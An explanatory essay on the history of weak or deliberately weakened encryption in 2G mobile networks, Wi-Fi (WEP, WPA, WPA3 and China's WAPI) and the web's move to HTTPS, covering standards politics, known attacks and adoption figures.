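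Letting the network choose the cipher meant that different countries could use different ones and engineers could add new ones later. But it also makes a phone only as safe as the weakest option it accepts, because a downgrade attack can move the phone to a weaker 2G cipher, or from 4G or 5G to 2G.

A weak cipher can expose calls that were encrypted with a strong one, because GSM calculates the session key the same way for both. An attacker can record a call made under the strong cipher, later get the phone to use the same key with the weak one, work out the key from the weakly encrypted traffic, and then decrypt the recording. Adding a better cipher therefore gives limited protection until phones stop accepting the worse one.

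### The dispute over key length

The original cipher for calls, A5/1, had an effective key length of 54 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker may have to try, so a 54-bit key has about 18 quadrillion possible values, 64 times as many as a 48-bit key.

Four engineers who had worked on GSM told the Norwegian newspaper Aftenposten that political pressure had shortened the encryption key (Færaas, 2014, *We Were Pressured to Weaken the Mobile Security in the 80's*). Computing's *GSM mobile security was weakened after pressure from the UK* reports that they had first proposed 128 bits, assuming this would be secure for 15 years. One of the engineers, Jan Arild Audestad, recalled that Britain wanted 48 bits and that the West Germans objected because they feared East German spying. The compromise was a 64-bit key with the last ten bits set to zero. Peter van der Arend, a former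 developer at the Dutch operator KPN, gave the same figures to a Dutch website that month. Crypto Museum's *GSM* reports that he attributed the pressure to GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency.

The engineers agree on the numbers, but the reason for them is less certain. Thomas Haug, one of GSM's main architects, said a British delegate told him the secret services wanted to eavesdrop more easily (The Local, *Britain lobbied to weaken security on GSM phones*, 2014). This is second-hand evidence about events some 25 years earlier. Michel Mouly, another member of the team, said other countries were also involved, but would say only that they were not Western European. *Vulnerability by Design in Mobile Network Security* (Jøsang, Miralabé and Dallot, 2015) blames European governments that wanted to make interception easy for law enforcement.

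The standards engineers gave a different reason for the short key. *Report to SMG Plenary* (2000), from 3GPP, the international body that now maintains mobile standards, says that stronger algorithms "were not exportable" at the time. This is compatible with the other accounts, because governments restricted the export of encryption partly to keep reading foreign traffic. In 1994, the security researcher Ross Anderson had also described, at second hand, a dispute between the intelligence agencies of NATO countries in which the Germans wanted strong encryption. It seems fairly safe to conclude that governments caused the weakness, but not that Britain alone did.

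Audestad maintained that 128-bit encryption would have been uncrackable even in 2014. Its security would also have depended on the cipher's design, and a longer key wouldn't have stopped a fake base station from turning encryption off.

### Getting rid of the weaker cipher for calls

The designers also produced A5/2, an even weaker cipher meant for Eastern bloc countries. *A brief history on the withdrawal of the A5/2 ciphering algorithm* (2010), by Harald Welte, a developer of open-source mobile software, uses meeting reports to reconstruct how the cipher was withdrawn. By 1999, cryptographers expected attackers to be able to break A5/2 in real time. In August 2003, three researchers published a practical attack, and the industry realised that downgrading a phone to A5/2 could also expose recorded A5/1 calls. The remedy was to remove A5/2 from every phone, including those of customers whose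 own operator had never used it.

Withdrawing A5/2 took until 2007, according to the timeline in *A52 Withdrawal* (2016), a page by the open-source mobile project Osmocom. In mid-2006 some manufacturers were reluctant to drop A5/2 because operators, mainly in North America, still used it. The GSMA replied that A5/2 protected calls no better than no encryption, so those networks might as well run unencrypted until they upgraded. Some people in the industry worried that phones would then display a warning that alarmed customers. The GSMA noted that operators could turn the warning off through the SIM card.

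3GPP's security group agreed in October 2006 to bar A5/2 from new phones, but a record reproduced by FreeCalypso, another open-source phone project, shows that the group's parent body rejected the change. The security group approved a new version of the change in July 2007. Welte counts eight years of delay, from 1999, while Osmocom counts four, from 2003. Counting from 1999 is fairer for customers on A5/2 networks, and counting from 2003 is fairer for everyone else, since they had no obvious reason to worry about A5/2 before that year's attack.

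The replacement for A5/1 also spread slowly. 3GPP published a stronger cipher, A5/3, in May 2002 and wanted phones and networks to support it by October 2004. In May 2007 the GSMA's security group found "virtually no support" for it. The earliest successful live-network tests listed by Osmocom took place in Switzerland in November 2009, with ten handsets from seven manufacturers. That same year, an attack using precomputed tables broke A5/1. A5/3 kept the old way of calculating session keys, so an attacker could break it the way others had broken A5/1.

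### A 64-bit key with 40-bit security

Data connections on 2G have their own ciphers. A group of experts at ETSI, the European telecoms standards institute, designed the first, GEA-1, in 1998. It had a 64-bit key and was required to be "generally exportable". Two researchers worked out the secret design and broke the cipher on stage in 2011, but they didn't publish the details of their attack. Beierle, Derbez and colleagues published the first full analysis, *Cryptanalysis of the GPRS Encryption Algorithms GEA-1 and GEA-2* (2021), after obtaining the design from an anonymous source.

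GEA-1 uses the key to fill three registers, A, B and C, with 31, 32 and 33 bits, then combines their output into a stream of bits that scrambles the data. Anyone who learns the registers' starting contents can calculate the key. A and C hold 64 bits between them, so they should have close to 2⁶⁴ possible starting states. Beierle and colleagues found that only 2⁴⁰ ever occur, about 17 million times fewer. In simplified terms, an attacker can list the possible states of B in a table, then try those of A and C until one combines with a table entry to match a short stretch of known traffic. In 2022 Amzaleg and Dinur recovered a key in an average of 2.5 hours on a laptop (*Refined Cryptanalysis of the GPRS Ciphers GEA-1 and GEA-2*).

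To test whether the weakness could be accidental, Beierle and colleagues generated a million random variants of the registers. None came close to being as weak. In Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *A backdoor in mobile phone encryption from the 90s still exists* (2021), Beierle compares the odds of this happening by chance to those of getting all six numbers right in the German lottery twice in a row. This is strong evidence that somebody weakened the cipher on purpose, and the export requirement gives a motive.

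The reason for choosing exactly 40 bits is less clear. Beierle and colleagues suggest only that 40 bits may have been the limit for getting approval. A French decree of 1998 relaxed the rules for encryption that took no more than 2⁴⁰ attempts to break, which matches a 40-bit key. But that exemption covered use and import, and the decree separately exempted civilian mobile phones that lacked end-to-end encryption.

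GEA-2, a better cipher, arrived about a year after GEA-1, when governments eased their export controls. It is also weak, but the best attack that Beierle and colleagues found takes about 34 times as much work as breaking GEA-1 and requires the attacker to know 1,600 bytes of the traffic, compared with 65 bits for GEA-1. ETSI nevertheless waited until 2013 to bar GEA-1 from phones, and the ban had little effect. Beierle and colleagues tested six phone models from 2016 to 2018, including the iPhone XR and the Samsung Galaxy S9, and all still accepted GEA-1.

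The most likely reason phones still supported GEA-1 after it was banned is that nobody was checking. Network effects don't explain it, because none of the 100 operators worldwide in a survey cited by Beierle and colleagues preferred GEA-1, so a manufacturer could have removed it without losing customers. After Beierle and colleagues reported the problem, the GSMA told the phone and chip makers. The Global Certification Forum, which runs the industry's certification scheme for phones, added two tests for the problem, which became available in January 2021. The GSMA had backed the same kind of test for A5/2 in 2006, so the industry could probably have introduced tests for GEA-1 when it banned it. The tests apply to phones before they go on sale, while older phones depend on software updates.

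GEA-1 posed little practical danger by 2021. According to Ruhr-Universität Bochum, most data then travelled over 4G, with further encryption. An attacker could still use GEA-1 to recover the key of an earlier session that a stronger cipher had protected. But 38 of the 100 operators surveyed preferred no encryption, which exposed their customers' 2G data more directly than GEA-1 did.

Accounts of what happened to GEA-2 conflict. The university announced in June 2021 that ETSI had decided phones should no longer support it. Vodafone had proposed this the month before, in 3GPP's *Removal of GEA2 due to security concerns* (2021). Yet a draft letter of February 2022, 3GPP's *Reply LS on Non-Support of Ciphering Algorithm GEA1* (2022), states that the security group had not decided whether to phase GEA-2 out, and Amzaleg and Dinur describe the algorithm as still mandatory. The university probably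 reported an intention as a decision. It is unclear whether a ban followed.

### Why 3G did not protect its users

3G, which operators introduced in the early 2000s, made authentication mutual. The network's first message contains a code calculated from the secret on the SIM card, and the phone checks this code before it replies. A fake base station doesn't know the secret, so it can't produce a valid code. A workable alternative to GSM's one-way check has therefore existed for more than 20 years.

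But 3G phones, and the 4G and 5G phones that followed, also had to work where there was only 2G. A phone connects to 2G automatically if it finds nothing else, and Google warns that an attacker can trigger the same switch remotely. Jøsang and colleagues call 2G the "weakest link" that limits the security of mobile networks in general.

If one phone maker had removed the fallback while others kept it, its phones would have lost service in some places. Google left the choice to users. Android 12, released in 2021, added a setting that turns off 2G in the phone's modem, the part that handles radio connections, but still allows emergency calls over 2G. Android 14 let employers turn off 2G on phones they manage and gave users a separate setting to refuse unencrypted connections.

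The setting stays off when the user travels, even to places that have only 2G. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Disable 2G*, a phone cannot reliably tell that it is roaming on a 2G network, because a fake base station can imitate a foreign one. An attacker could exploit a phone that turned 2G back on by itself. Travellers who need 2G for coverage must therefore turn it on themselves and give up the protection.

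A setting that users have to find mostly helps people who already know about the risk. Google has since reduced the need for users to find it themselves. Android 16's Advanced Protection Mode turns 2G off, and Android 17 lets operators choose whether 2G is on by default, according to Android Authority's *T-Mobile is about to eliminate a major vulnerability from its network* (2026). Apple's phones drop 2G only in Lockdown Mode (Trzupek, *The 2G sunset closed a network. It didn’t close the attack*, 2026).

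### The end of 2G in the United States

*End of an era* (Schenck, 2026) reports that T-Mobile switched off the last major 2G network in the United States on 3 August 2026. AT&T had closed its network in 2017 and Verizon around 2020. According to Fierce Network's *T-Mobile to shut down 2G GSM network this summer* (2026), T-Mobile kept 2G for customers with old equipment, by the end mostly connected devices, and for foreign visitors whose phones could use 4G for data but needed an older network for calls. T-Mobile spent about two and a half years working with foreign operators before it could close the network without cutting visitors off.

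T-Mobile retired its 3G network in July 2022 but kept 2G, which was less secure, running for four more years. PhoneArena's *T-Mobile customers using old devices will be happy after carrier's latest announcement* attributes this order to the millions of vending machines, industrial systems and other devices that still used 2G. Operators seem to have chosen which network to close first based on who still needed it, with little regard for security.

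Many of these devices are expensive to move off 2G because their owners have to replace the hardware on site. Trzupek estimates that about four million lines stopped working when AT&T closed its 2G network, most of them used by machines. He works for DigiCert, which sells security for such devices.

The shutdown removed the legitimate 2G service, but phones can still connect to 2G, and an attacker with a fake base station doesn't need T-Mobile's network. Unless the user has turned 2G off, the phone may connect to the fake station as it did before August, and the attacker can intercept its traffic or send it fraudulent texts that bypass the operator's filters. The shutdown did make such attacks easier to recognise, since a 2G signal that appears to come from a major US network is now suspicious, but Trzupek says almost nobody is watching for one.

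American phone users no longer have much reason to keep 2G on at home, but they may need it abroad. Trzupek lists India, Brazil and Mexico among the countries with working 2G networks and no announced closing date. Manufacturers sell similar phones around the world, so the countries slowest to close 2G affect which networks phones accept everywhere.

### Emergency calls from cars

An EU safety law may have given operators another reason to keep old networks. Regulation (EU) 2015/758 required new models of cars and light vans to have eCall from 31 March 2018. After a serious crash, eCall automatically dials 112, the European emergency number, and sends the car's location. The original version sends the location as tones within an ordinary voice call and works only on 2G and 3G networks.

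4G was already in wide use when the EU passed the law, but the original choice was reasonable because a standard for eCall over 4G was not ready. 3GPP completed its part in 2017, and other European standards had to follow. Changing the law took longer. A 2024 amendment requires new models to use the successor, Next Generation eCall, which works over 4G and 5G, from 1 January 2026, and extends this to all new cars from 1 January 2027. In the meantime, manufacturers kept selling cars that depend on 2G or 3G. If a car sold in December 2026 lasts 15 years, it will need one of those networks until 2041.

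Operators plan to close them well before that. Swisscom began shutting down 2G at the end of 2020, Deutsche Telekom has announced a shutdown for mid-2028, and British operators have agreed to end both 2G and 3G by 2033. Techzine's *2G-netwerk* reports that the Dutch operator KPN has closed 3G but will keep 2G until 2027. Security Management's *2G van KPN stopt december 2025 definitief* had reported an earlier plan to close 2G in December 2025. Where 3G has closed, older eCall systems can use only 2G, which has weaker authentication.

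It is hard to tell how much eCall has delayed any of these closures. The regulation places duties on car makers and does not require operators to keep 2G running. KPN said it postponed its closure because a relatively large group still used the network, and Dutch security firms use 2G as a backup connection for alarm systems. T-Mobile kept 2G until 2026 in a country with no eCall rule. Alarms, machines and roaming visitors might therefore have kept Europe's 2G networks open even without eCall.

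The law's effect on the installed base is clearer. It added millions of cars that cannot use a newer network, and their owners did not choose the technology. If an operator closes its last 2G or 3G network while those cars are on the road, their automatic emergency calls will have to go through another operator's, if one is within range.

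## Wi-Fi encryption and China's rival standard

Wi-Fi is the trade name for wireless networks that follow the 802.11 standards of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). The first of these standards, published in 1997, included an encryption method called Wired Equivalent Privacy (WEP). Cryptographers broke WEP in 2001 and manufacturers were selling a replacement by 2003, but a few networks still used WEP in the 2020s. A mobile operator can replace the equipment on its own masts, whereas Wi-Fi access points, usually built into routers, belong to millions of separate households and firms. In the early 2000s, China also tried to make its own wireless security standard compulsory.

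### How WEP failed

WEP uses a cipher called RC4, which turns a key into a long stream of random-looking bytes called the keystream. The sender scrambles a message by combining it with the keystream. Reusing a key is dangerous because the same key always produces the same keystream. An eavesdropper can combine two messages scrambled with the same keystream to cancel it out, and may then be able to work out both messages.

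To vary the key, WEP puts a 24-bit number in front of the secret and changes that number for each packet of data. But 24 bits allow only about 16.8 million values, so a network sending 1,000 packets a second would use them all in under five hours. If devices picked the numbers at random, the first repeat would come after about 5,000 packets, or five seconds.

The keys are also closely related, because each one is a different number followed by the same secret, and the number is sent unencrypted. Fluhrer, Mantin and Shamir (2001), in *Weaknesses in the Key Scheduling Algorithm of RC4*, showed how an eavesdropper can use this to recover the secret. RC4 begins by shuffling a list of 256 numbers, and each step of the shuffle uses the next byte of the key. The first three bytes are the unencrypted number, so the eavesdropper can work out the first three steps. For certain values of that number,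 the fourth step, which uses the first secret byte, has a good chance of determining the first byte of the keystream. The eavesdropper can calculate that keystream byte because WEP packets start with a known value.

Each such packet points to the correct secret byte about 5% of the time and to any given wrong value about 0.4% of the time. After 60 of these packets, the correct value should have about three votes and each wrong value about 0.2. The eavesdropper then knows four bytes of the key and can start on the fifth.

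A longer key barely helps against this attack. A 104-bit secret has about 18 quintillion times as many possible values as a 40-bit one, but the attacker recovers it one byte at a time and so has to find only 13 bytes instead of 5. Within a week of the paper's publication, other researchers had carried out the attack on real equipment, and free tools soon automated it.

The weakness came from how WEP used RC4. Fluhrer and colleagues pointed out that web browsers used the same cipher without this weakness, because their encryption protocol thoroughly mixed the secret with the visible number before passing the result to RC4. A safer design was therefore known before 2001, but owners of Wi-Fi equipment had no standard version of it to install.

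### A repair for old equipment

The IEEE began work on a full replacement, called 802.11i, but businesses and households needed something sooner. In October 2002 the Wi-Fi Alliance, the industry association that certifies Wi-Fi products, announced Wi-Fi Protected Access (WPA), which used parts of the unfinished standard that would run on products already on the market. The Alliance expected most manufacturers to offer software updates. The first certified products were due in shops in May 2003, according to the Wi-Fi Alliance (2003).

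WPA keeps RC4 but mixes a fresh key for every packet, which defeats the 2001 attack. It replaces the 24-bit number with a 48-bit counter, so numbers do not repeat and a device can reject old packets that an attacker resends. It also adds a check code to detect forged packets, which WEP could not reliably do.

The check code was weaker because it had to run on old hardware. In *Wireless LAN Security Solution*, a set of slides for a US government workshop, Housley (2002) reported that the network cards were already using 90% of their processing power. Housley put the code's strength at about 30 bits and called this the best possible in the time available. The designers had aimed for only about 20 bits. At that strength, an attacker would need about half a million attempts on average to get one forgery accepted, which takes nine minutes at 1,000 packets a second. WPA therefore makes a device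 change its key after detecting a forgery and allows only one such change a minute. At one attempt a minute, half a million attempts take about a year.

The IEEE finished 802.11i in 2004, and the alliance began certifying products for it that September under the name WPA2. WPA2 replaces RC4 with AES, a much stronger cipher that the US government had adopted. Most access points needed only new software for WPA, but the full standard required hardware that supported AES, according to Network Computing. When the US standards agency NIST recommended this level of security to federal agencies, Grimes (2006) noted in *NIST helps make WLANs more secure* that some agencies might have to replace all their wireless equipment. For older devices, NIST suggested adding a separate layer of encryption.

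Releasing WPA first was probably right, because it protected equipment that could never have run WPA2. But the temporary fix also stayed in use. Sophos (2018) surveyed Perth, Australia, and found that a quarter of access points still supported WPA's encryption or other outdated methods.

### What the certification mark could do

The Wi-Fi Alliance has no legal authority over manufacturers, but it controls the Wi-Fi certification mark. It tests whether products from different companies work together, which buyers can't easily check in a shop. In eWeek's *Wi-Fi Alliance to Promote WLAN Security*, one technology manager said the certification sticker helped him screen out products more quickly. A manufacturer could sell equipment without the mark, but risked losing buyers like him.

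The alliance used this power twice. It has required WPA for all certification since September 2003, as it later confirmed, and it made WPA2 compulsory for new certified products in March 2006. Nearly 600 products already had WPA2 certification by then, according to the alliance's *WPA2™ Security Now Mandatory for Wi-Fi CERTIFIED™ Products* (2006), so the rule mainly forced slower manufacturers to catch up. It also gave all manufacturers the same deadline, so none had to worry that a competitor would save money by leaving WPA2 out. Browser makers later gained similar power over websites.

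The mark had no effect on equipment already in people's homes, because it helped manufacturers only when they sold new products. The rule required new products to support WPA2 but did not require anyone to turn it on. In 2006, manufacturers told eWeek (*The Final Final Nail in WEPs Coffin?*) that they could not abandon WEP while so many old laptops and network cards depended on it. A household with one such laptop might keep its new router on WEP so that everything could connect.

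### How long WEP lasted

Researchers can measure this by travelling through a city and recording the security settings that access points broadcast. *Wi-Fi Deployment in Dublin*, by Malone, Murphy and Duffy, reports surveys of one suburb in 2002 and 2022. The same eWeek article gives results from a 2006 paper on London and Seattle. Dark Reading's *'Warbiking' Experiment Exposes One In Four Hotspots Have Poor, Or No, Security* covers a larger London survey by the security company Sophos, which Sophos (2014) repeated in San Diego. *In Numeris Veritas*, by Kampourakis, Smiliotopoulos and colleagues (2025), uses a public database to study industrial sites around the world.

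| Place and year | Networks | Share using WEP | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dublin suburb, 2002 | 21 | 14% | Malone and colleagues |
| London, 2006 | 400 | about 38% | eWeek |
| Seattle, 2006 | 2,539 | about 43% | eWeek |
| London, 2012 | 106,874 | 19% | Dark Reading |
| San Diego, 2014 | 8,048 | 3% | Sophos |
| Perth, 2018 | about 8,000 | 0.3% | Sophos |
| Dublin suburb, 2022 | 13,570 | 0.2% | Malone and colleagues |
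| Industrial sites, 2025 | 1,087 | 6.3% | Kampourakis and colleagues |

In 2002, WEP was the only standard encryption available, and 18 of the 21 Dublin networks used no encryption. Many owners who set up encryption over the next few years therefore chose a method that was already broken. The surveys cover different places, so they do not form a single trend, but they suggest that WEP was still common nine years after WPA went on sale and had almost disappeared from ordinary streets about a decade later.

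The industrial figure is higher, perhaps because factories keep machines longer than households keep routers. But it may not be typical, because Kampourakis and colleagues searched for networks with names containing words such as "Siemens" or "plant", and an owner who advertises a network's purpose may also be careless about its encryption.

Internet providers could improve security in homes that the certification mark did not reach, because a provider that supplies the router can replace it without the customer needing to know what WEP is. *Not All ISPs Equally Secure Home Users*, a study of 7,847 access points in Leeds, found that WEP was more common among customers of BT, the largest British provider, than among customers of most other providers. The study attributes the differences between providers partly to their upgrade policies.

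The delay did real damage. WPA had been on sale for about two years when hackers broke the WEP encryption at T.J. Maxx, an American chain of shops, in 2005. They went on to steal 45 million customer records, according to The Outline's *Over the air*.

### WPA3 and its compatibility mode

The alliance introduced WPA3 in 2018. With WPA2, an attacker can record a device joining a home network and then test millions of passwords offline. WPA3 makes the attacker contact the network for each guess.

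WPA3 has been compulsory for new certified products since 2020, but few networks use it. *A machine learning approach for detecting WPA3 downgrade attacks* (Tareef, Allawi and colleagues, 2025) cites a figure of 0.84% of access points. IT-Online reports that the security company Kaspersky found WPA3 on 2.9% of networks in a survey of three Mexican cities before the 2026 World Cup. Kaspersky's *Wardriving assessment across Mexico* puts WPA2 at 78% to 81%, depending on the city.

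*Why is WPA3 adoption so slow* (Nayanajith, 2026) gives a higher estimate. In data from HPE-Juniper, which sells network equipment to businesses, about 10% of Wi-Fi logins use WPA3, and only 1% of those use the home version. This estimate is compatible with the lower one because counting logins gives busy office networks more weight than counting access points does.

Access points can run in a transition mode that accepts both WPA2 and WPA3. Old devices are supposed to ignore any security options they don't recognise, but some misread them and fail to connect. Internet providers then get calls from customers whose printers have stopped working, and Nayanajith says many providers strongly resist the mode for this reason. Transition mode also lets attackers downgrade connections from WPA3 to WPA2.

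The alliance's answer is a compatibility mode in which the access point looks to old devices like an ordinary WPA2 network. It puts the WPA3 options in a separate part of its broadcast, which old devices skip. But most current WPA3 devices also skip that part, so they may connect with WPA2 even when no attacker is present. *Wi-Fi 7 and WPA3 Security Compatibility* (2026), from the cable industry's research laboratory, CableLabs, calls this a chicken-and-egg problem. Access points will not use the mode until devices support it, and device makers have little reason to support it until access points use it.

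The alliance can be stricter where there is no old equipment. *WPA3 Deployment Challenges* (Nayanajith, 2026) explains that in the 6 GHz radio band, which Wi-Fi began using only recently, the alliance permits only WPA3 and a form of encryption for networks without passwords. It also requires WPA3 for Wi-Fi 7, the latest generation, so people who buy Wi-Fi 7 for its speed also get better security. These rules will take time to matter in places like the Mexican cities, where over 95% of networks used the old 2.4 GHz band.

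### China's attempt to set its own standard

In May 2003 China issued two standards for wireless networks that would become compulsory on 1 December, according to a timeline in *WAPI* (Rollins, 2004), a presentation by an American industry group. The standards required a security method called WAPI in place of WEP. Foreign manufacturers could get the technology only by working with a Chinese company from an official list. The list had two dozen companies according to *China's WAPI Policy* (Cromer, 2005), but 11 according to Ellinger (2006).

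China's security argument was strong against WEP, which was broken, but weaker against WPA, which was already on sale, and 802.11i, which was about a year away. InformationWeek reported that China later claimed WAPI was more secure than 802.11i too, but Cromer found it unclear whether WAPI was more secure than Wi-Fi.

China kept WAPI's cipher secret until January 2006, so outsiders could not check the claim that it was secure, which made the claim hard to believe. The Chinese government treated encryption as something the state should control, and a State Encryption Management Committee took part in the 2003 talks with foreign industry. WEP's design was weak even though it was published, but outsiders broke it in only four years, whereas the weakness in the secret GEA-1 cipher took over twenty years to document in full.

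American companies objected most to the partnership rule. In Internet News' *Wi-Fi Leaders Want to Zap Beijing's WAPI*, the head of their trade group called it unacceptable to make foreign firms produce goods jointly with Chinese competitors. China Economic Review's *Wireless standard rejected* reported a widespread belief that China wanted to rely less on foreign technology and help its own companies. The security concern could still have been valid, but security alone did not require a list of approved partners.

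China first postponed the deadline to June 2004. Intel and Broadcom, two large chipmakers, said they would not make WAPI equipment, and the US Trade Representative listed the plan among the greatest obstacles to open competition in telecommunications, according to Converge Digest's *China backs down on wireless*. In April 2004, after a day of talks in Washington, Vice Premier Wu Yi agreed to delay the requirement indefinitely, according to eWeek's *China Delays Proprietary Wireless Encryption Protocol* (2004).

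China then sought approval for WAPI from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), where 802.11i was also a candidate. Its delegates walked out of a meeting in Frankfurt in February 2005, alleging that the IEEE was breaking ISO rules to promote its own standard, Government Technology reports. ISO put both proposals to a ballot, and members could approve both, either or neither. In March 2006 they approved 802.11i and rejected WAPI, which only eight of 25 members supported. WAPI's advocates accused the other side of "dirty tricks". The IEEE also complained about the process, but offered to work on combining WAPI with the existing standards.

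### Why WAPI lost

The economists Carl Shapiro and Hal Varian, in *The Art of Standards Wars* (1999), list seven assets that help a company win a standards war: an installed base, intellectual property, the ability to innovate, an early start, manufacturing capability, strength in complementary products, and reputation. They also stress managing buyers' expectations.

The Wi-Fi companies had most of these assets. By March 2006 the Wi-Fi Alliance had certified more than 2,500 products, and buyers knew its mark. WPA2 also worked with WPA equipment, so customers could upgrade in stages. Intel and Broadcom refused to build WAPI products, which gave everyone else a reason to expect WAPI to fail. China had manufacturers and its own technology, but its main advantage was control over access to a large market. It dropped the mandate before anyone could see whether the chipmakers would really give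 up that market.

A state that introduces a safety requirement late is therefore in a weak position if it insists on a design that only its own companies control. China could instead have banned WEP and accepted any method that met a published level of security. Manufacturers could have met that rule with WPA or, later, WPA2, and the objection about forced partnerships would not have applied. But the rule would not have helped Chinese companies in the same way. The effect of China's lateness also cannot be separated from that of American trade pressure. The episode is not a clear case of lock-in either, because nobody showed that the losing standard was better.

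WAPI survived in China. Redmond Channel Partner's *China's wireless encryption standard rejected* (2006) reported that officials still planned to promote it at home after the ballot. Regulators later required mobile phones with Wi-Fi to support WAPI as well. The first iPhone officially sold in China, in 2009, had no Wi-Fi, and a 2010 version supported both standards. Foreign companies were thus willing to add WAPI for the Chinese market. It gave domestic developers a guaranteed place in each phone there without replacing the international standard.

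## The move from unencrypted to encrypted websites

HTTP, the protocol that browsers and websites use to exchange pages, has no encryption. Anyone who controls part of the network between them, such as a Wi-Fi hotspot, can read or change a page. HTTPS, which dates from the mid-1990s, sends the same messages through an encrypted connection. Most page loads used HTTP for about two more decades, but HTTPS then became the norm within roughly five years. This makes the web a strong counterexample to the idea that an insecure early standard is permanent.

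### How a browser checks a website

The encryption in HTTPS comes from a protocol now called Transport Layer Security (TLS). In simplified form, a visit to a bank's website starts like this.

1. The browser sends an opening message that lists the versions of TLS and the ciphers it supports.
2. The bank's server picks a version and a cipher. It sends back a certificate, which links the site's name to a public key.
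3. The browser checks that the name is correct and that a certificate authority it trusts has signed the certificate. It also checks that the server holds the matching secret key.
4. Both sides calculate a session key and use it to encrypt everything that follows.

Unlike a 2G network, an HTTPS website has to prove its identity. Browser makers decide which certificate authorities to trust.

Online shops needed encryption early because customers typed in credit card numbers. Other sites had less reason to use it. *The State of https Adoption on the Web*, a 2025 paper from the browser maker Mozilla, says plain HTTP was probably acceptable for the web's first users, scientists who wanted to share their research freely. HTTPS was also difficult to set up, and a certificate could cost hundreds of dollars a year, according to Mozilla's Internet Health Report. Site owners paid for the certificates,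 although the risk of spying fell mostly on visitors.

### Free certificates

Let's Encrypt is a certificate authority that issues free certificates. The nonprofit Internet Security Research Group (ISRG) announced it in November 2014 and issued the first certificate in September 2015. Software on the website's server requests a certificate, and Let's Encrypt replies with a challenge that only someone who controls the site's domain name can meet, such as placing a given file on the site. If the server passes, it receives a certificate valid for 90 days, which the software renews automatically.

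A new certificate authority also faces an installed base problem, because browsers and old devices reject certificates from authorities that aren't on their lists of trusted authorities. IdenTrust, an established company already on those lists, solved this by vouching for Let's Encrypt with its own signature. ISRG (2025) acknowledges that it could not have launched Let's Encrypt without this help.

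Automation made Let's Encrypt very cheap to run. According to figures quoted in Changelog's *Let's Encrypt has issued 1 billion certificates*, it served about 46 million websites in June 2017 on an annual budget of $2.61 million, and nearly 192 million in 2020 on about $3.35 million. The annual cost per website fell from about six cents to less than two. Many site owners did nothing, because hosting companies such as Squarespace and Shopify built the service into their platforms. By 2019, Let's Encrypt had more valid certificates than all other browser-trusted authorities combined (Aas, Barnes and colleagues, *Let's Encrypt*, 2019).

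### Pressure from browsers and search engines

Free certificates removed most of the cost of switching to HTTPS, while browser makers and Google's search engine gave sites reasons to switch. In early 2017 Chrome and Firefox began warning people about to enter a password or card number on an HTTP page. Chrome then extended its "not secure" label to any HTTP page where people entered data and to all HTTP pages in its private browsing mode, as Google's *Say “yes” to HTTPS* describes. Chrome later labelled every HTTP page.

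Browser makers also limited powerful new features to encrypted pages, including service workers, which are scripts that can keep parts of a website working offline. Google ranked encrypted sites slightly higher in its search results, calling encryption "a very lightweight signal".

Nobody seems to have measured how much each of these contributed. *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web* (Felt, Barnes et al., 2017) attributes the growth among the most popular sites to public demand for privacy and to the features that required HTTPS, and the growth among smaller sites to Let's Encrypt and the publishing platforms. This fits what each group needed, since large companies could always afford certificates. The paper also cites a study that found a 23% rise in the number of leading websites with certificates between 2012 and 2013, before Let's Encrypt existed.

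### The share of encrypted pages

Browser makers can measure HTTPS use directly because many users let their browsers report statistics. Google (2016) announced that more than half of page loads in desktop Chrome were encrypted. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) gives Chrome's figures for the following years.

| Period | Share of page loads encrypted | Browser | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
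| 2014 | under 30% | Firefox | Kerschbaumer and colleagues |
| 2015 | about 30–45% | Chrome | Thompson and colleagues |
| November 2016 | over 50% | Chrome on desktop | Google |
| 2017 | 64% | Chrome on Android | Google |
| About 2020 | about 95–99% | Chrome | Thompson and colleagues |
| Early 2025 | 92.1% | Firefox | Kerschbaumer and colleagues |
| October 2025 | 95% | Chrome on Windows | Thompson and colleagues |

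The two browsers have different users and count page loads differently, so the lower Firefox figure for 2025 does not mean that encryption declined after 2020. Firefox's figures are not all comparable with each other either, because its older method undercounts HTTPS. That method gave just over 80% for the end of 2024. For 2026, *Securing the Web with HSTS-Enforced* (2026) still uses the 92.1% figure, and Google describes the encrypted share only as an "overwhelming majority".

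HTTPS also looks more widespread when measured by page loads than by number of websites, because people spend so much time on a few large sites. In February 2017, when most desktop browsing was already encrypted, 87% of the world's 100 most popular sites supported HTTPS. Of the top million sites, only 40% supported it, and only 10% sent visitors to the encrypted version automatically.

Countries that started late have mostly caught up. In 2017 the typical Firefox user loaded 33% of pages over HTTPS in South Korea and 37% in Japan, far less than in most other countries. By early 2025 the overall shares were 91.2% in South Korea and 93.8% in Japan. Among the countries that Kerschbaumer and colleagues examined, Sudan had the lowest share, at 51.2%, and Denmark had the highest, at 98%.

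### What is still unencrypted

Most of the remaining gap comes from local addresses, such as the settings page of a home router. In the Firefox data for early 2025, these made up 5.5% of all page loads and other HTTP pages made up 2.4%, so local addresses accounted for about 70% of the unencrypted total. Excluding them raises Chrome's figures to 98% on Windows and from 84% to nearly 97% on Linux, whose users include many developers and system administrators.

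A certificate authority can't issue an ordinary certificate for a local address such as 192.168.0.1, because nobody owns the address and it leads to a different device in each home. The danger of an unencrypted connection is also smaller there, since an attacker would have to be on the same local network.

The remaining unencrypted traffic has several causes. Some devices are too old for modern encryption and no longer receive updates. Some organisations lack the staff or don't see HTTPS as a priority, and some countries block or degrade encrypted traffic, according to Google's *HTTPS encryption on the web*. Many sites use HTTP only to redirect visitors to an encrypted page, but an attacker can still intercept that first request and send the visitor somewhere else.

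Websites can partly close this opening with a setting called HTTP Strict Transport Security (HSTS). It makes the browser use only HTTPS for that site on later visits, but it cannot protect the first one. Browsers therefore come with a list of sites whose owners have asked for HTTPS from the start. The list had about 106,000 entries in early 2025, a tiny fraction of the web.

### Chrome's new default

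In October 2025, Google announced that Chrome would start asking users for permission before opening any public site without HTTPS, and that it planned to do this for everyone a year later, with Chrome 154. DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026), in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections*, confirmed on 21 October 2026 that the warning was on by default for all users, as planned. Google had turned it on earlier that year for the more than one billion people who use Chrome's stronger security mode.

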